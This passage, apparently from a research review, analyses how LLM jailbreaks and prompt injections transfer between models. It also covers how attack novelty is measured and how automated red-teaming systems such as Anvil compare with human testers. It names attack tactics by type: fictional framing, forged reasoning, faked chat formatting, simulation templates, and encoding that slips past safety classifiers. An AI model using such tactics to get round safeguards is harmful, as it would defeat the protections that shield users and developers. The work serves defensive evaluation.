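Mao and colleagues then designed one patch for each family and tested the patches for the seven families that occurred in one scenario. The patches cut each family's success rate by an average of 36 points. Fictional framing and faked signs of trust remained much more successful than the other five, so each of those two families may contain more than one problem.

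## Whether attacks carry over to other models

Most of the searches described so far ran against one model or a small group of models. The attacks they found matter to other developers only if they transfer, meaning that they also work on models they weren't developed against. Four different things can transfer:

- an exact string, which someone copies to a second model without changing a character
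- a template, where a few words change to suit the new request and the rest stays the same
- a tactic, which somebody uses to write a new prompt for the second model
- an algorithm, which runs again on the second model and finds a new prompt there

*Claudini*'s search programs are an example of the last kind, since they worked on unrelated models but had to find new suffixes there.

A tactic usually works on more models than any single prompt based on it, because whoever writes the prompt can adapt it to each model. This also makes tactics harder to test fairly. If the writer keeps revising the prompt in response to a new model's replies until something works, it's hard to tell how much the original tactic contributed.

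### Testing for transfer

In the simplest test, a researcher develops an attack on model A, sends it unchanged to model B and has a judge score the replies. The test needs two controls.

An attack's success rate on a second model depends partly on how that model behaves without the attack. Koala-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 32% of one set of requests when researchers asked without using an attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy therefore subtract the success rate without the attack from the rate with it in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

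The other control is to replay the attack on A. A model's output is usually partly random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time. If it works on A only half the time, a 45% success rate on B is close to complete transfer.

Even with both controls, a researcher can make transfer look stronger than it is by trying many strings and reporting the best. Suppose 19 of 20 suffixes never work on B and the other works on 60% of requests. The 60% figure is accurate, but the average success rate across all 20, which is 3%, is a much better guide to how well the next suffix will work.

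Counting any success across several tries also gives higher success rates than a single try would. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to every prompt and used the best one to decide whether an attack had succeeded on the second model. This is reasonable if the worry is a persistent attacker. Angell and colleagues also warn that weak judges inflate estimates of transfer.

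The choice of the second model also matters. Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B have the same developer and similar training, so an attack that works on both may still fail on every other model family.

### The dispute over GCG suffixes

The title of the 2023 paper that introduced GCG describes its attacks as "universal and transferable." According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), suffixes developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, had success rates above 85% on GPT-3.5 and above 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1.

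Meade and colleagues tested the claim on 13 open models. They made three suffixes with each of three sets of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023, and let each search run for up to 24 hours. They then tried the suffixes on the same 25 harmful requests used in the search, which should have made success easier.

The suffixes had some effect on a few models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the average gain in success rate was close to zero. Suffixes developed directly on these six models didn't transfer reliably either. Those from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

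When Meade and colleagues followed the 2023 procedure and took the best of three suffixes, they still got success rates similar to the 2023 paper's on the four open models that both studies had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. The same procedure produced no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the 2023 paper had not reported transfer results for. They conclude that the two studies disagree mainly because theirs covered a wider range of models.

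The final version of Meade and colleagues' paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title and adds tests of the genetic AutoDAN and of BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token without gradients. Both attacks transferred inconsistently too. Meade and colleagues call transfer inconsistent when suffixes from one source fail on most other models, and they don't rule out a suffix that works widely.

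They suggest that the difference comes from how developers trained the models. The six resistant models had been through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had only learned to imitate good replies were much easier to attack. After 100 steps of GCG, suffixes had raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on most of the imitation-trained models, but had not raised it at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling models.

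However, a direct test didn't support this explanation. Meade and colleagues used each method to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They think the model or the dataset may have been too small. The test also isolated the training method, but the six resistant models differed from the others in their data as well, and some had been through extensive human red-teaming.

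Another paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, concludes the opposite, that a GCG suffix is inherently transferable even if the search used one model and one request. Its evidence is the performance of the best suffix. Both claims can be true, because the best of many suffixes can transfer widely even if a typical one doesn't. An attacker needs only one good suffix, but finding it takes tries on the target or a similar model.

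### Why attacks transfer

Angell and colleagues provide the best evidence on what makes two models vulnerable to the same attacks. They applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

The researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models are. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations in each model were most similar to its own. Two models count as similar if their lists overlap a lot. The researchers then checked how well an attack's average score on one model predicted its success on the other.

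The predictions were better for similar models. No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The measure shows whether attacks that are strong on one model tend to be the ones that succeed on the other, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

Angell and colleagues also made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the imitator's own refusals so that it would still be able to refuse. In one of three pairs, this raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all three pairs, both the published jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

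The training data included none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests, so the imitator must have picked up the shared weakness from ordinary behaviour. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the paper, argues that transfer comes from these shared representations "rather than incidental flaws". The experiment is good evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, but it doesn't rule out other causes, because imitation training can change a model in other ways.

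This may also explain part of the 2023 result. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, so it already imitated the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT. Success on GPT-3.5 was therefore partly success on a model similar to Vicuna, and the same suffixes' weaker results on GPT-4 are unsurprising.

Whether an attack transfers also depends on where it enters the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that change a language model's internal activations instead of its input text. These attacks jailbroke the model they were built for but failed on others. Language models can all take the same text as input, but each represents it differently internally. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses this idea to explain why jailbreaks hidden in images usually fail to transfer, since each model converts images into activations in its own way.

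Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that GCG suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Qwen was also easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes than Llama was with its own, so the difference may come from Qwen's weakness as much as from the quality of Llama's suffixes.

### One-way transfer in a public competition

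A prompt-injection competition in late 2025 showed the same pattern on much stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make an AI agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks once on each of the 13 models and on two others. The replayed attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5%) and most often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). Success rates also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally succeeded against.

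| Model the attacks originally beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (original target) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Many attacks failed when the organisers replayed them on the model they had originally worked against. The replay success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models, so a transfer rate of 44% may not be far below the same attacks' success rate when replayed on the original model.

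A single transfer rate for a whole competition is hard to interpret because the direction of transfer matters so much. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the share of attacks that transferred in earlier tests on the same platform at 15–50%, but those transfers could also have followed a one-way pattern.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Only 44 of the replayed attacks had originally beaten Opus 4.5, and it was beaten in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those scenarios were the easiest to attack, the other models would have done badly in them against almost any decent attack. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others,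 which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated transfer. A fairer test would compare attacks on robust and vulnerable models within the same scenario.

Attacks built on one template can also work on many models. The organisers searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical text. The largest group had 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63, and they all present the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the data, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks like these may exploit weaknesses shared by different models.

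To compare tactics, Dziemian and colleagues had language models label the submissions and group the labels, then finalized a list of 27 tactics by hand. In the replays, three tactics transferred best, each succeeding about 30% of the time: supplying a ready-made harmful command, faking the formatting that separates parts of a conversation, and faking earlier messages. These averages come mostly from attacks on the weaker models, so they are a poor predictor of how well the tactics would work on Opus 4.5.

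### Replaying GPT-Red's attacks

Attacks transferred less in OpenAI's replay test, where those that an early GPT-Red found against one of nine defenders often failed on the other eight. Many of the strings were therefore specialised, which is useful to know for a developer deciding whether one model's attacks are enough to test another. The tactics may still transfer, since a small rewrite to match the second model's formatting or style of reasoning might have made a failed attack work. OpenAI could have tested this by having a writer adapt each failed attack to the new defender a fixed number of times, without seeing the defender's replies. If most of the adapted attacks worked, the nine defenders would share a weakness even though the original strings didn't transfer.

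In another test, OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run on GPT models that GPT-Red hadn't trained against. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This resembles the one-way pattern in the competition, but all the models came from OpenAI, which had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. Some of the difference may therefore come from the later models having learned to resist similar attacks.

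### Transfer and novelty

An attack that works on nine models may well be more important than one that works on a single model, but it isn't any more likely to be new. Whether an attack transfers depends on what the models have in common, not on whether the attack was already known.

Old attacks often transfer well. All 33 strategies that Angell and colleagues tested were already public, and the strong ones still carried over between similar models. In the competition, one of the three most successful tactics was to promise the model rewards or threaten it with punishment, which researchers had described long before. The simulation template that worked on nine models is also a version of fictional framing, one of the oldest jailbreak tactics.

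A new attack can also work on very few models. The attacks on internal activations in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* were built for that study and worked only on the models they targeted. A GCG suffix that works on one version of Llama 2 but not another is almost certainly a new string. A tactic could also be limited to one model if it relied on a quirk in that model's training, and it would still be new.

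Forged reasoning, GPT-Red's strongest candidate for a new attack, shows that an attack's success on other models can be a poor guide to whether it is new. According to OpenAI, forged reasoning works reliably against a wide range of models. But faking the target's chain of thought was also the most successful tactic in the late-2025 competition, where it appeared in nearly 14,000 submissions months before either Ye and colleagues or OpenAI published their papers. The participants' versions may have been cruder, and OpenAI's undated discovery could have come earlier. Even so, many people were already using the basic idea by the time of the competition. Replaying the attack on other models could not have revealed this earlier use, which a search of competition records could have found.

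The tactic didn't transfer unusually well in the competition either. It succeeded in 27% of replays, slightly less often than the older tricks of faking messages and formatting. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because models expect different formats for their reasoning. They had also switched reasoning off for most of the models, so the tactic might work better when it is on.

Transfer provides some evidence of novelty in one situation. If several careful developers have trained their models against all the well-known attacks, an attack that beats all of those models is less likely to be a well-known one. This evidence comes from the models' resistance to known attacks rather than the number of models beaten, so success on ten poorly defended models adds almost nothing. An attack that works nearly everywhere is more likely to have been found already, because many people have had the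 chance to find it.

Transfer is much better evidence of a shared weakness than of two attacks being the same, because different tactics can exploit a common mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports that a direction in a model's activations, extracted from one type of jailbreak, could be used to weaken other types with quite different wording. Two tactics that transfer to the same models may exploit the same weakness, but confirming this requires examining the models or testing a fix.

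The main practical use of a transfer test is to decide who needs a warning. Telling the client may be enough if an attack works only on the client's model, but if it works on several developers' models, they all need to know, even if the tactic is years old. The competition's organisers similarly published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model, but withheld the strings that worked more widely from the public.

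They also gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but shared the full dataset only with government institutes in the UK and the US. This limits the risk of leaks, but it is poorly suited to one-way transfer. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 were among the most likely to work on other companies' models, and those companies wouldn't automatically receive them.

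## Measuring novelty and counting distinct attacks

Replaying an attack on other models can't show whether it is new, so researchers have built separate measures of novelty. Many of these actually measure variety, which is how much a generator's attacks differ from one another, rather than how much they differ from attacks already known. A generator that uses ten known tactics equally often would score high on such a measure, while one that finds a new tactic and repeats it a thousand times would score low.

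### Distance between prompts

The measures that are easiest to compute use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, and a generator's diversity score is often the average distance between pairs of its prompts.

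Unfortunately, the harmful request inside an attack determines much of its embedding. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 50 harmful requests, two published lists of strategies and two embedding models. With one list and one model, prompts that shared both a request and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. Across all four combinations, changing the request had about two to five times the effect of changing the strategy.

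A generator that uses one role-play script for 500 crimes can score higher on diversity than one that tries 20 tactics on a single crime. But a developer that wants to know how many defences it needs would rank the second generator higher.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI researchers report that their attacker did well on the usual diversity metrics but often relied on "a relatively small set of tactics." They formed this impression by reading the attacks rather than counting tactics, and it led them to base their reward for variety on a measure of an attack's style and tactics.

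CoFiBreak, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, uses a similar correction. It removes the information about the request from each embedding before comparing prompts. During training, the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and each one gets the score

1 − max cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the corrected embedding of the attack, vⱼ is that of another attack in the group, and the maximum is over all the others. A single near-copy is enough to give an attack a low score. The program also compares each attack with its nearest neighbours from earlier in training, so the attacker can't simply reuse a template on the next request. Only attacks that work well enough earn these rewards, since otherwise the attacker could earn them with varied nonsense.

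The correction leaves mostly the persona, the framing and the output format. These are closer to the tactic, but two role-play prompts with very different characters may still be far apart. Song and colleagues therefore add another reward for using named strategies that the rest of the group neglects. They report that CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival on three leading models. They counted strategies from an existing list, so the result shows that CoFiBreak uses more of the known strategies, not that it invents new ones.

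### Distance from earlier attacks

Other measures compare each attack with a collection of earlier ones. In the system that Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRed*, describe, a language model repeatedly writes whole attack programs, and the best ones survive to inform the next generation. The system usually selects programs by success rate, but it can also select them for novelty. The novelty of a successful prompt p is then its average distance from the most similar earlier successes in the same run:

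N(p) = (1/k) Σⱼ d(p, qⱼ)

where q₁ to qₖ are the k nearest earlier successes and d is the distance between embeddings. A program's score is the average novelty of its successful prompts. When Yuan and colleagues selected for this score, the average distance between successful attacks kept rising from one generation to the next.

This formula compares the run only with its own history. The first role-play prompt in a run would get a high score even though people have used role-play since 2022, and a switch to an unfamiliar kind of crime would probably raise the score too.

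Yuan and colleagues also claim that their best program contains "emergent red-teaming strategies" and doesn't merely recombine the two systems the search started with. The strategies may be new relative to those two systems, but Yuan and colleagues trace several of them to existing papers in the training data of GPT-5, which wrote the program. In one series of ten generations, attack templates and the mixing and mutating of old prompts each appeared ten times, and a technique for suppressing refusals appeared eight times. Yuan and colleagues say this repetition prevents the discovery of novel attacks. The series seems to have selected for success, so it doesn't contradict the rising distances in the other experiment. But distances can rise even when strategies repeat, because one template can produce prompts about very different subjects.

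A comparison with attacks from outside the run is more demanding. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, use a Novelty Score that they define as the distance from known seeds and public benchmark patterns. They give this definition only in words, with no formula. A natural way to write such a score would be

N(x) = 1 − max sim(x, r)

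where sim is the similarity between two attacks and the maximum is over every attack r in the reference set. An attack with a score of 0.4 would have a similarity of 0.6 to the closest known attack. But Wei and colleagues could have used an average instead of a maximum, or compared something other than embeddings. Other teams therefore can't easily check the finding that 12 of the 47 vulnerabilities they found in GPT-OSS-20B were novel.

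Experts also rated the novelty of each vulnerability from 1 to 10. The rating covers failures that are "previously undocumented or uncommon", so a rare but well-documented failure could get a high mark. Wei and colleagues then combine the ratings into one number:

0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

Under this scoring system, a vulnerability is high-severity if its total is at least 7. A vulnerability with a severity of 5 could reach a total of 8 by scoring 10 on the other three ratings. A client would do better to get the four ratings separately, because an old attack that does serious harm and a new one that does little need different responses.

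### The effective number of tactics

Sorting attacks by tactic avoids the problem of distances that mostly reflect the subject. The simplest result is a count of the tactics, but a count treats a tactic that appears once like one that appears 900 times. Entropy takes the proportions into account. If tactic i accounts for a share pᵢ of the successes, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the effective number of tactics is 2^H. With n equally common tactics, this number is exactly n. It falls towards 1 as one tactic comes to dominate.

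Suppose a vendor reports 1,000 successes, of which 850 (85%) use one tactic and three other tactics account for 50 (5%) each. The main tactic contributes 0.85 × 0.234 = 0.20 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.22 bits. H is therefore about 0.85 bits, and the effective number of tactics is about 1.8. The results include four tactics but are less varied than results split evenly between two.

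A vendor can't raise this number by padding its results with rewordings of the main tactic. If the generator wrote another 1,000 rewordings that all worked, the count of successes would double, but the effective number would fall to 1.4.

The same property makes the measure poor at detecting rare discoveries. If 999 successes use role-play and one uses a tactic nobody has seen before, the effective number is 1.01, even though that one success could easily be the most valuable in the file. The number is also the same whether the tactics are all old or all new, so it needs to be reported with the plain count of tactics and the count of new ones.

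### Self-RedTeam's claim of novelty

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective number to support a claim that its attacker finds new strategies. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles, so the defender keeps adapting, as in GPT-Red's training. The paper compares this attacker with one trained against a fixed defender.

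GPT-4o labeled about 250 attacks from each attacker, giving each attack the one tactic that dominated it from a list of 35. The list came from WildTeaming, a 2024 project that collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots.

| | Self-RedTeam | Attacker with a fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy | 2.20 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |

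This is good evidence that a changing defender makes the attacker more varied. The size of the difference is less certain, because the figures cover all the attacks in the sample, not just the successful ones. Some also came from harmless requests that the attacker had to make look suspicious. For those alone, the effective numbers were closer, at about 4.9 and 3.3.

The evidence for new strategies is much weaker. Five tactics account for about 99% of Self-RedTeam's attacks:

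- playing down the request with milder language
- embedding it in a detailed context
- implying the harm without stating it
- giving the request a moral justification
- using coded language or pseudonyms

All five were on the list of 35 tactics before the experiment began. Self-RedTeam may still have found a new one, because GPT-4o would have had to put an unlisted tactic under the closest listed one. Sorting attacks into known tactics can show how varied they are without showing whether any are new.

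Even a perfect list would also often miss a rare tactic, because the sample may be too small to include it. A tactic that makes up one attack in 200 has a 29% chance of not appearing among 248 attacks.

Liu and colleagues offer perplexity as further evidence. Self-RedTeam's attacks had a perplexity of 24.7 under the original, untrained model, compared with 8.6 for a baseline. (The main text says the baseline was the attacker with a fixed defender, while an appendix says it was the untrained model.) But unusual subjects and awkward sentences also raise perplexity, as does the gibberish in GCG's suffixes, which mostly serve one known purpose.

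The embedding scores suggest a more modest achievement. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker with a fixed defender, but in a test on one Llama model they were only about 4% more diverse than what the model wrote before any training. Perhaps self-play helps mainly by preventing training from making the attacks repetitive.

Finally, Liu and colleagues point out that the defender learned to resist attacks it had once failed against. This shows only that the attacks were new to the defender.

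### More attacks but a weaker defence

Variety matters in practice when developers train models on the attacks they find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful generator also provides better training material. It used two generators that learn to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) had presented PISmith as a way to test whether defences hold up against an attacker that adapts to them.

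Both generators attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He et al. then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 different tasks with three attacks that neither had been trained on: TAP, a genetic search, and a fixed attack that forges chat formatting. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour.

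The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 (15%) | 8 (20%) |
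| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15%) | 5 (12.5%) |

PISmith's larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four cases, but the difference was large only in the first case and was one or two tasks in the others. The two Llama cases are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because PISmith found only 1,783 attacks on that model and RL-Hammer 1,671. The 40 tasks were unusually hard to defend. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

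The training method seems to have mattered at least as much as which attacks the models trained on. Imitation left both models less vulnerable than reinforcement learning did, whichever collection they learned from, but it also made them worse at ordinary tasks. Llama completed 40% of its normal tasks before training and about 16% after imitation, so some of its apparent resistance may come from completing fewer tasks of any kind. The experiment therefore shows that a collection with thousands more successful attacks can fail to improve a defence, but not that the extra attacks weaken it.

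He and colleagues think the generators found a few strategies that worked, such as pretending the user's task is finished, and kept reusing them. Both generators have safeguards against repetition, but these act on wording. RL-Hammer can reward low word overlap or a large embedding distance. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choice and reduces that reward once its attacks start to work. He and colleagues add that RL-Hammer's creators saw their attacker satisfy the diversity checks by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start.

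### A list built from the attacks themselves

To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed a measure that ignores wording but doesn't depend on a fixed list of tactics. Theirs works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm looks for a small set of components that can be combined to approximate the embeddings of all these explanations. Each component represents a strategy.
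3. For another attack, the program finds the components that best reproduce its explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack, and the program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1.

They call the result the Explainability Score. A reworded old attack should score close to 1, and an attack that uses a missing strategy should score close to 0. Their generator, PIPETTE-Red, gives a successful attack an extra reward equal to 1 minus this score.

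They built such a list from each generator's attacks after every 25 steps of training and checked how well the list explained the attacks that forge chat formatting. If a generator kept finding new strategies, its list should have explained more and more of these attacks. RL-Hammer's average score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped rising or drifted down after the first two checks. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

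These results fit the explanation, but there are two reasons for caution. All the test attacks belonged to one family, so a generator could have found many other strategies without raising its score. PISmith's decline is also odd, because a growing collection can't lose strategies. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded out rarer ones when the algorithm chose its components. If so, the score partly measures how well the algorithm summarises a repetitive collection.

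Agents trained with the full PIPETTE system were hijacked on at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks, even by attackers that kept adapting for about 250 tries. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so this result alone doesn't show how much the extra variety contributed.

Like AgenticRed's novelty measure, the Explainability Score compares attacks with others from the same run, so a tactic that has been public for years earns the full reward if the generator hasn't used it yet. The score also treats any combination of known components as already explained. A pair of old tactics that works only when used together would therefore earn almost nothing, even though it would count as a new tactic under the rule suggested earlier.

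### Why a reference set is never complete

When novelty is calculated as 1 minus the highest similarity to any attack in the reference set, adding a known attack to the set can lower a score but never raise it. Every reference set has gaps, and they can only make attacks look newer than they are. For the same reason, a score from last year is at best an upper limit on what the score would be today.

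Some gaps exist because people don't publish what they know. Developers keep reports private, bounty programmes delay disclosure, and users share jailbreaks in closed groups. For example, forged reasoning was common in the late-2025 competition before it appeared in papers, so anyone using only papers as the reference set would have wrongly classed it as new.

Other gaps appear as the technology changes. WildTeaming listed its 35 tactics in mid-2024, before reasoning models were widely available, so the list is very unlikely to include imitating a model's reasoning. Anyone who used it to sort GPT-Red's attacks would have to put forged reasoning in an older category, and the results would not show GPT-Red's most interesting discovery.

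A short list causes the opposite error by making old tactics look new, as with gradual escalation in ATTCK-R. The late-2025 competition used 27 tactics, WildTeaming has 35 and the persuasion attack PAP draws on 40, so the same set of attacks could produce a different number of "new" tactics with each list.

The attacker model's training data may also include public attacks that are missing from the reference set, such as one from an obscure forum post. If the model reproduces one of these from memory, the attack will look new.

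PIPETTE-Red handles a small version of the ageing problem by regularly updating its list of strategies and keeping the old entries. With a fixed list, the attacker could find one unlisted strategy and collect the novelty reward for it indefinitely. If the list were rebuilt from recent attacks alone, the attacker could return to strategies no longer on it and earn the reward again. A reference set for human use should also be updated regularly and keep old attacks, including those developers have fixed, because they are still known. It also needs a date and version number so that readers can tell what "new" meant at the time.

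### Who decides that two prompts share a tactic

The result depends heavily on how tactics are divided. Suppose the main tactic in the example with 1,000 successes is role-play, and someone splits it equally into "fictional characters" and "professional experts". The effective number rises from 1.8 to 3.2 with no new attacks. Counts of strategy clusters, such as the 36 in Anvil's results, depend on similar choices.

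A vendor that wants to report many discoveries has a reason to count similar attacks as separate tactics, and a developer that pays for each original finding has a reason to group them together. The two should agree on a written definition of a distinct tactic before the generator runs, and someone with no stake in the count should apply it.

Sorting 7,000 prompts by hand is tedious. Language models can do most of it, but the counts depend on their instructions. GPT-4o gave each of Self-RedTeam's attacks a single label, while CoFiBreak's judge records every strategy it finds in each turn of a conversation. A prompt that combines role-play with coded language would get one label under the first system and two under the second, so counts from the two systems aren't comparable. The model that writes the attacks shouldn't also define the tactics, because it may label ordinary variations as new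 tactics or, as happened in ATTCK-R, record the crime in a request as the method of attack.

The organisers of the late-2025 competition sensibly split this work between language models and people, but with any such split the labels still need to be checked. Two people could label the same random sample of attacks without seeing each other's answers or knowing which generator wrote each prompt. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague, and a difference between 4.6 and 1.9 effective tactics may partly reflect who did the labelling.

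If the two people disagree about whether a prompt works through role-play, they can often settle it by deleting the character and trying the prompt again, as suggested earlier for evolved prompts.

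## What automated systems find that human testers do not

Sorting attacks by tactic also lets researchers compare attack generators with people. The most detailed comparison so far is in a report Anthropic published in mid-November 2026 on Anvil, a red-teaming system that uses Claude to attack Anthropic's own safeguards. The report includes results from human testers who had attacked the same safeguards. Anvil was faster than the human testers and usually got better results from the same tactics, but the human testers used a wider range of tactics.

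### When people were ahead

Only a year earlier, human testers did better than automated methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested defences with automated attacks and with a competition of more than 500 human participants. The participants broke every defence they attacked, including some that the automated attacks had beaten only part of the time.

A few exceptional testers can account for most of the serious findings. In a public challenge in early 2025, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with a protected Claude model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels, but only one used a universal jailbreak, a template that works on many questions with little change. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier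 prototype of the safeguard had withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, though it also refused many harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak in which human red-teamers from government encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. No automated system attacked the same safeguards for comparison, so a good generator might have found the jailbreak too.

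Both attackers and safeguards have improved since then. Anvil breaks through more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so progress in the underlying models probably explains much of the change. Human testers have found it harder to make progress. In one bounty on Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards, testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others, according to the Chinese outlet 智东西.

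### How Anvil works

Anthropic wanted a faster way to test its safeguards because attackers can spend months on a model after its release, while the developer may have only days or hours beforehand. In February 2026 it set a target of having, by January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The target covered its classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges about chemical and biological weapons.

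Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel. Each one sends requests to the protected model and uses the replies to choose what to try next. Researchers can give it starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or asking in a foreign language.

Unlike Anthropic's previous automated system, Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complex strategies. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system completed 75. The improvement may come from the tools, a better attacker model or both.

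An outside vendor would struggle to copy this set-up with ordinary access to Claude. When Anthropic left the attacker model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request.

### Speed

Anvil's clearest advantage over human testers is that it needs fewer attempts. One campaign tried to make a protected model reveal reasoning that users don't normally see. 智东西 reports that human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. After 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks the experts found were about as serious as the worst Anvil found.

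However, the experts were almost certainly using automation as well. They sent about two million requests in total and took more than 27 hours to reach the first leak, at about one request per second, which is faster than anyone can write prompts. The comparison is between Claude, which reads each reply before choosing its next request, and people who probably sent requests in bulk with scripts. A scripted request probably costs much less than one of Claude's, so the 235-fold advantage in requests may overstate the advantage in cost.

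In the biological weapons tests, it also isn't clear that Anvil needed less work overall than the human testers. Anvil found jailbreaks in 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. But ten Claude sessions running in parallel for 48 hours would add up to 480 hours of work, slightly more than the 430 hours that people spent on the seven-week bounty. A developer with a release date cares more about elapsed time, though, and Anvil can finish before the model is released.

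### Skill with the same tactics

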